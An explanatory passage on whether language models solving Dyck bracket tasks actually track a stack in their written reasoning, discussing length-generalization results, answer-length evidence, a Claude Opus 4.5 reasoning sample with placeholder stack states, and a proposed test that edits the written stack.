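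Independent copying mistakes would produce an exponential decline like this, though other causes could too. The estimates of ν at the recommended settings were 27, 42, 39, 45 and 34 symbols, from the smallest model to the largest. Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models can handle longer problems. Their bracket results are weak evidence for this, because these estimates, which come from the version of their analysis that fitted those results best, show no clear increase with size.

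These are fairly small models trained on the outputs of a larger one, and are far from the best available in late 2026. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on the same Dyck-(30,5) task as its own small networks. The prompt contained the full stack algorithm, with instructions to follow it exactly and not to run code.

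Accuracy still fell rapidly as the strings got longer. The test could reach lengths of only about 1,000 because the models' reasoning used up much of the output they were allowed, so some of the difficulty came from the amount of text they had to write. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this test, so it doesn't establish what leading models can do now. A model that is allowed to run code can also write a short program with an ordinary stack, and its answers are then no evidence about stacks inside the network.

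### Does the text show the computation?

A written stack is much easier to read than a vector of activations, but it may not be what produced the answer. Laber and colleagues found that most of the models' answers contained the word "stack", as did nearly all of the larger models' answers. This makes it plausible that the models tried to use a stack, but a model can also output the word and then guess the answer without carrying out the steps.

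The length of the answers gives some reason for doubt. Writing one line for every symbol should at least double the length of the text when the string doubles in length, but correct answers became only about 1.5 times as long. However, fixed introductory text or stopping at the first mismatch would also slow the growth. For long strings, many of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses with little work written out.

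*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* reproduces part of a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning. The model copies the string and starts to go through it symbol by symbol, but it writes "[previous stack state]" and "[updated stack]" in place of the stack's contents. It then describes in general terms how brackets go on and off the stack. Because the passage never lists what is on the stack, it could not serve as a memory for it. If the model had the right contents at that point, they must have been somewhere else, such as in its activations. Counting mentions of a stack is therefore not enough to show that a model keeps track of one in its written reasoning, though a single sample can't show how common this is.

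When a model writes out the stack's contents, anyone can check them against a real stack. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) includes a task in which a model must find the first mistake in another model's written steps for a bracket string. One of the prompts includes an instruction to run the stack procedure independently and compare the results. This kind of check can establish that the written steps are correct, but not that the final answer depended on them.

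Written steps also don't have to describe a stack. The traces in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) represent the nested brackets as a tree and remove parts of it until only the answer is left. A model that learned to follow such traces could solve bracket problems by a human-readable procedure without pushing or popping anything.

Editing the written stack would be a better test of whether a model uses it. Suppose a model has read `([` and written the stack as `([`. A researcher could change the written stack to `({`, leave the original string alone, and ask for the next closing bracket. If the model outputs `}`, it is using the written stack. If it outputs `]`, it either used the original string or kept a record in its activations. Blocking attention to the original string after the edit could help distinguish these two possibilities.

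If the model consistently follows such edits, the text serves as the stack. The network then needs only to read the last bracket written and choose the next push or pop, much like the finite-state control of a pushdown automaton. This would be strong evidence that the model and its text together carry out the stack procedure, even if the network has no internal record of the open brackets.
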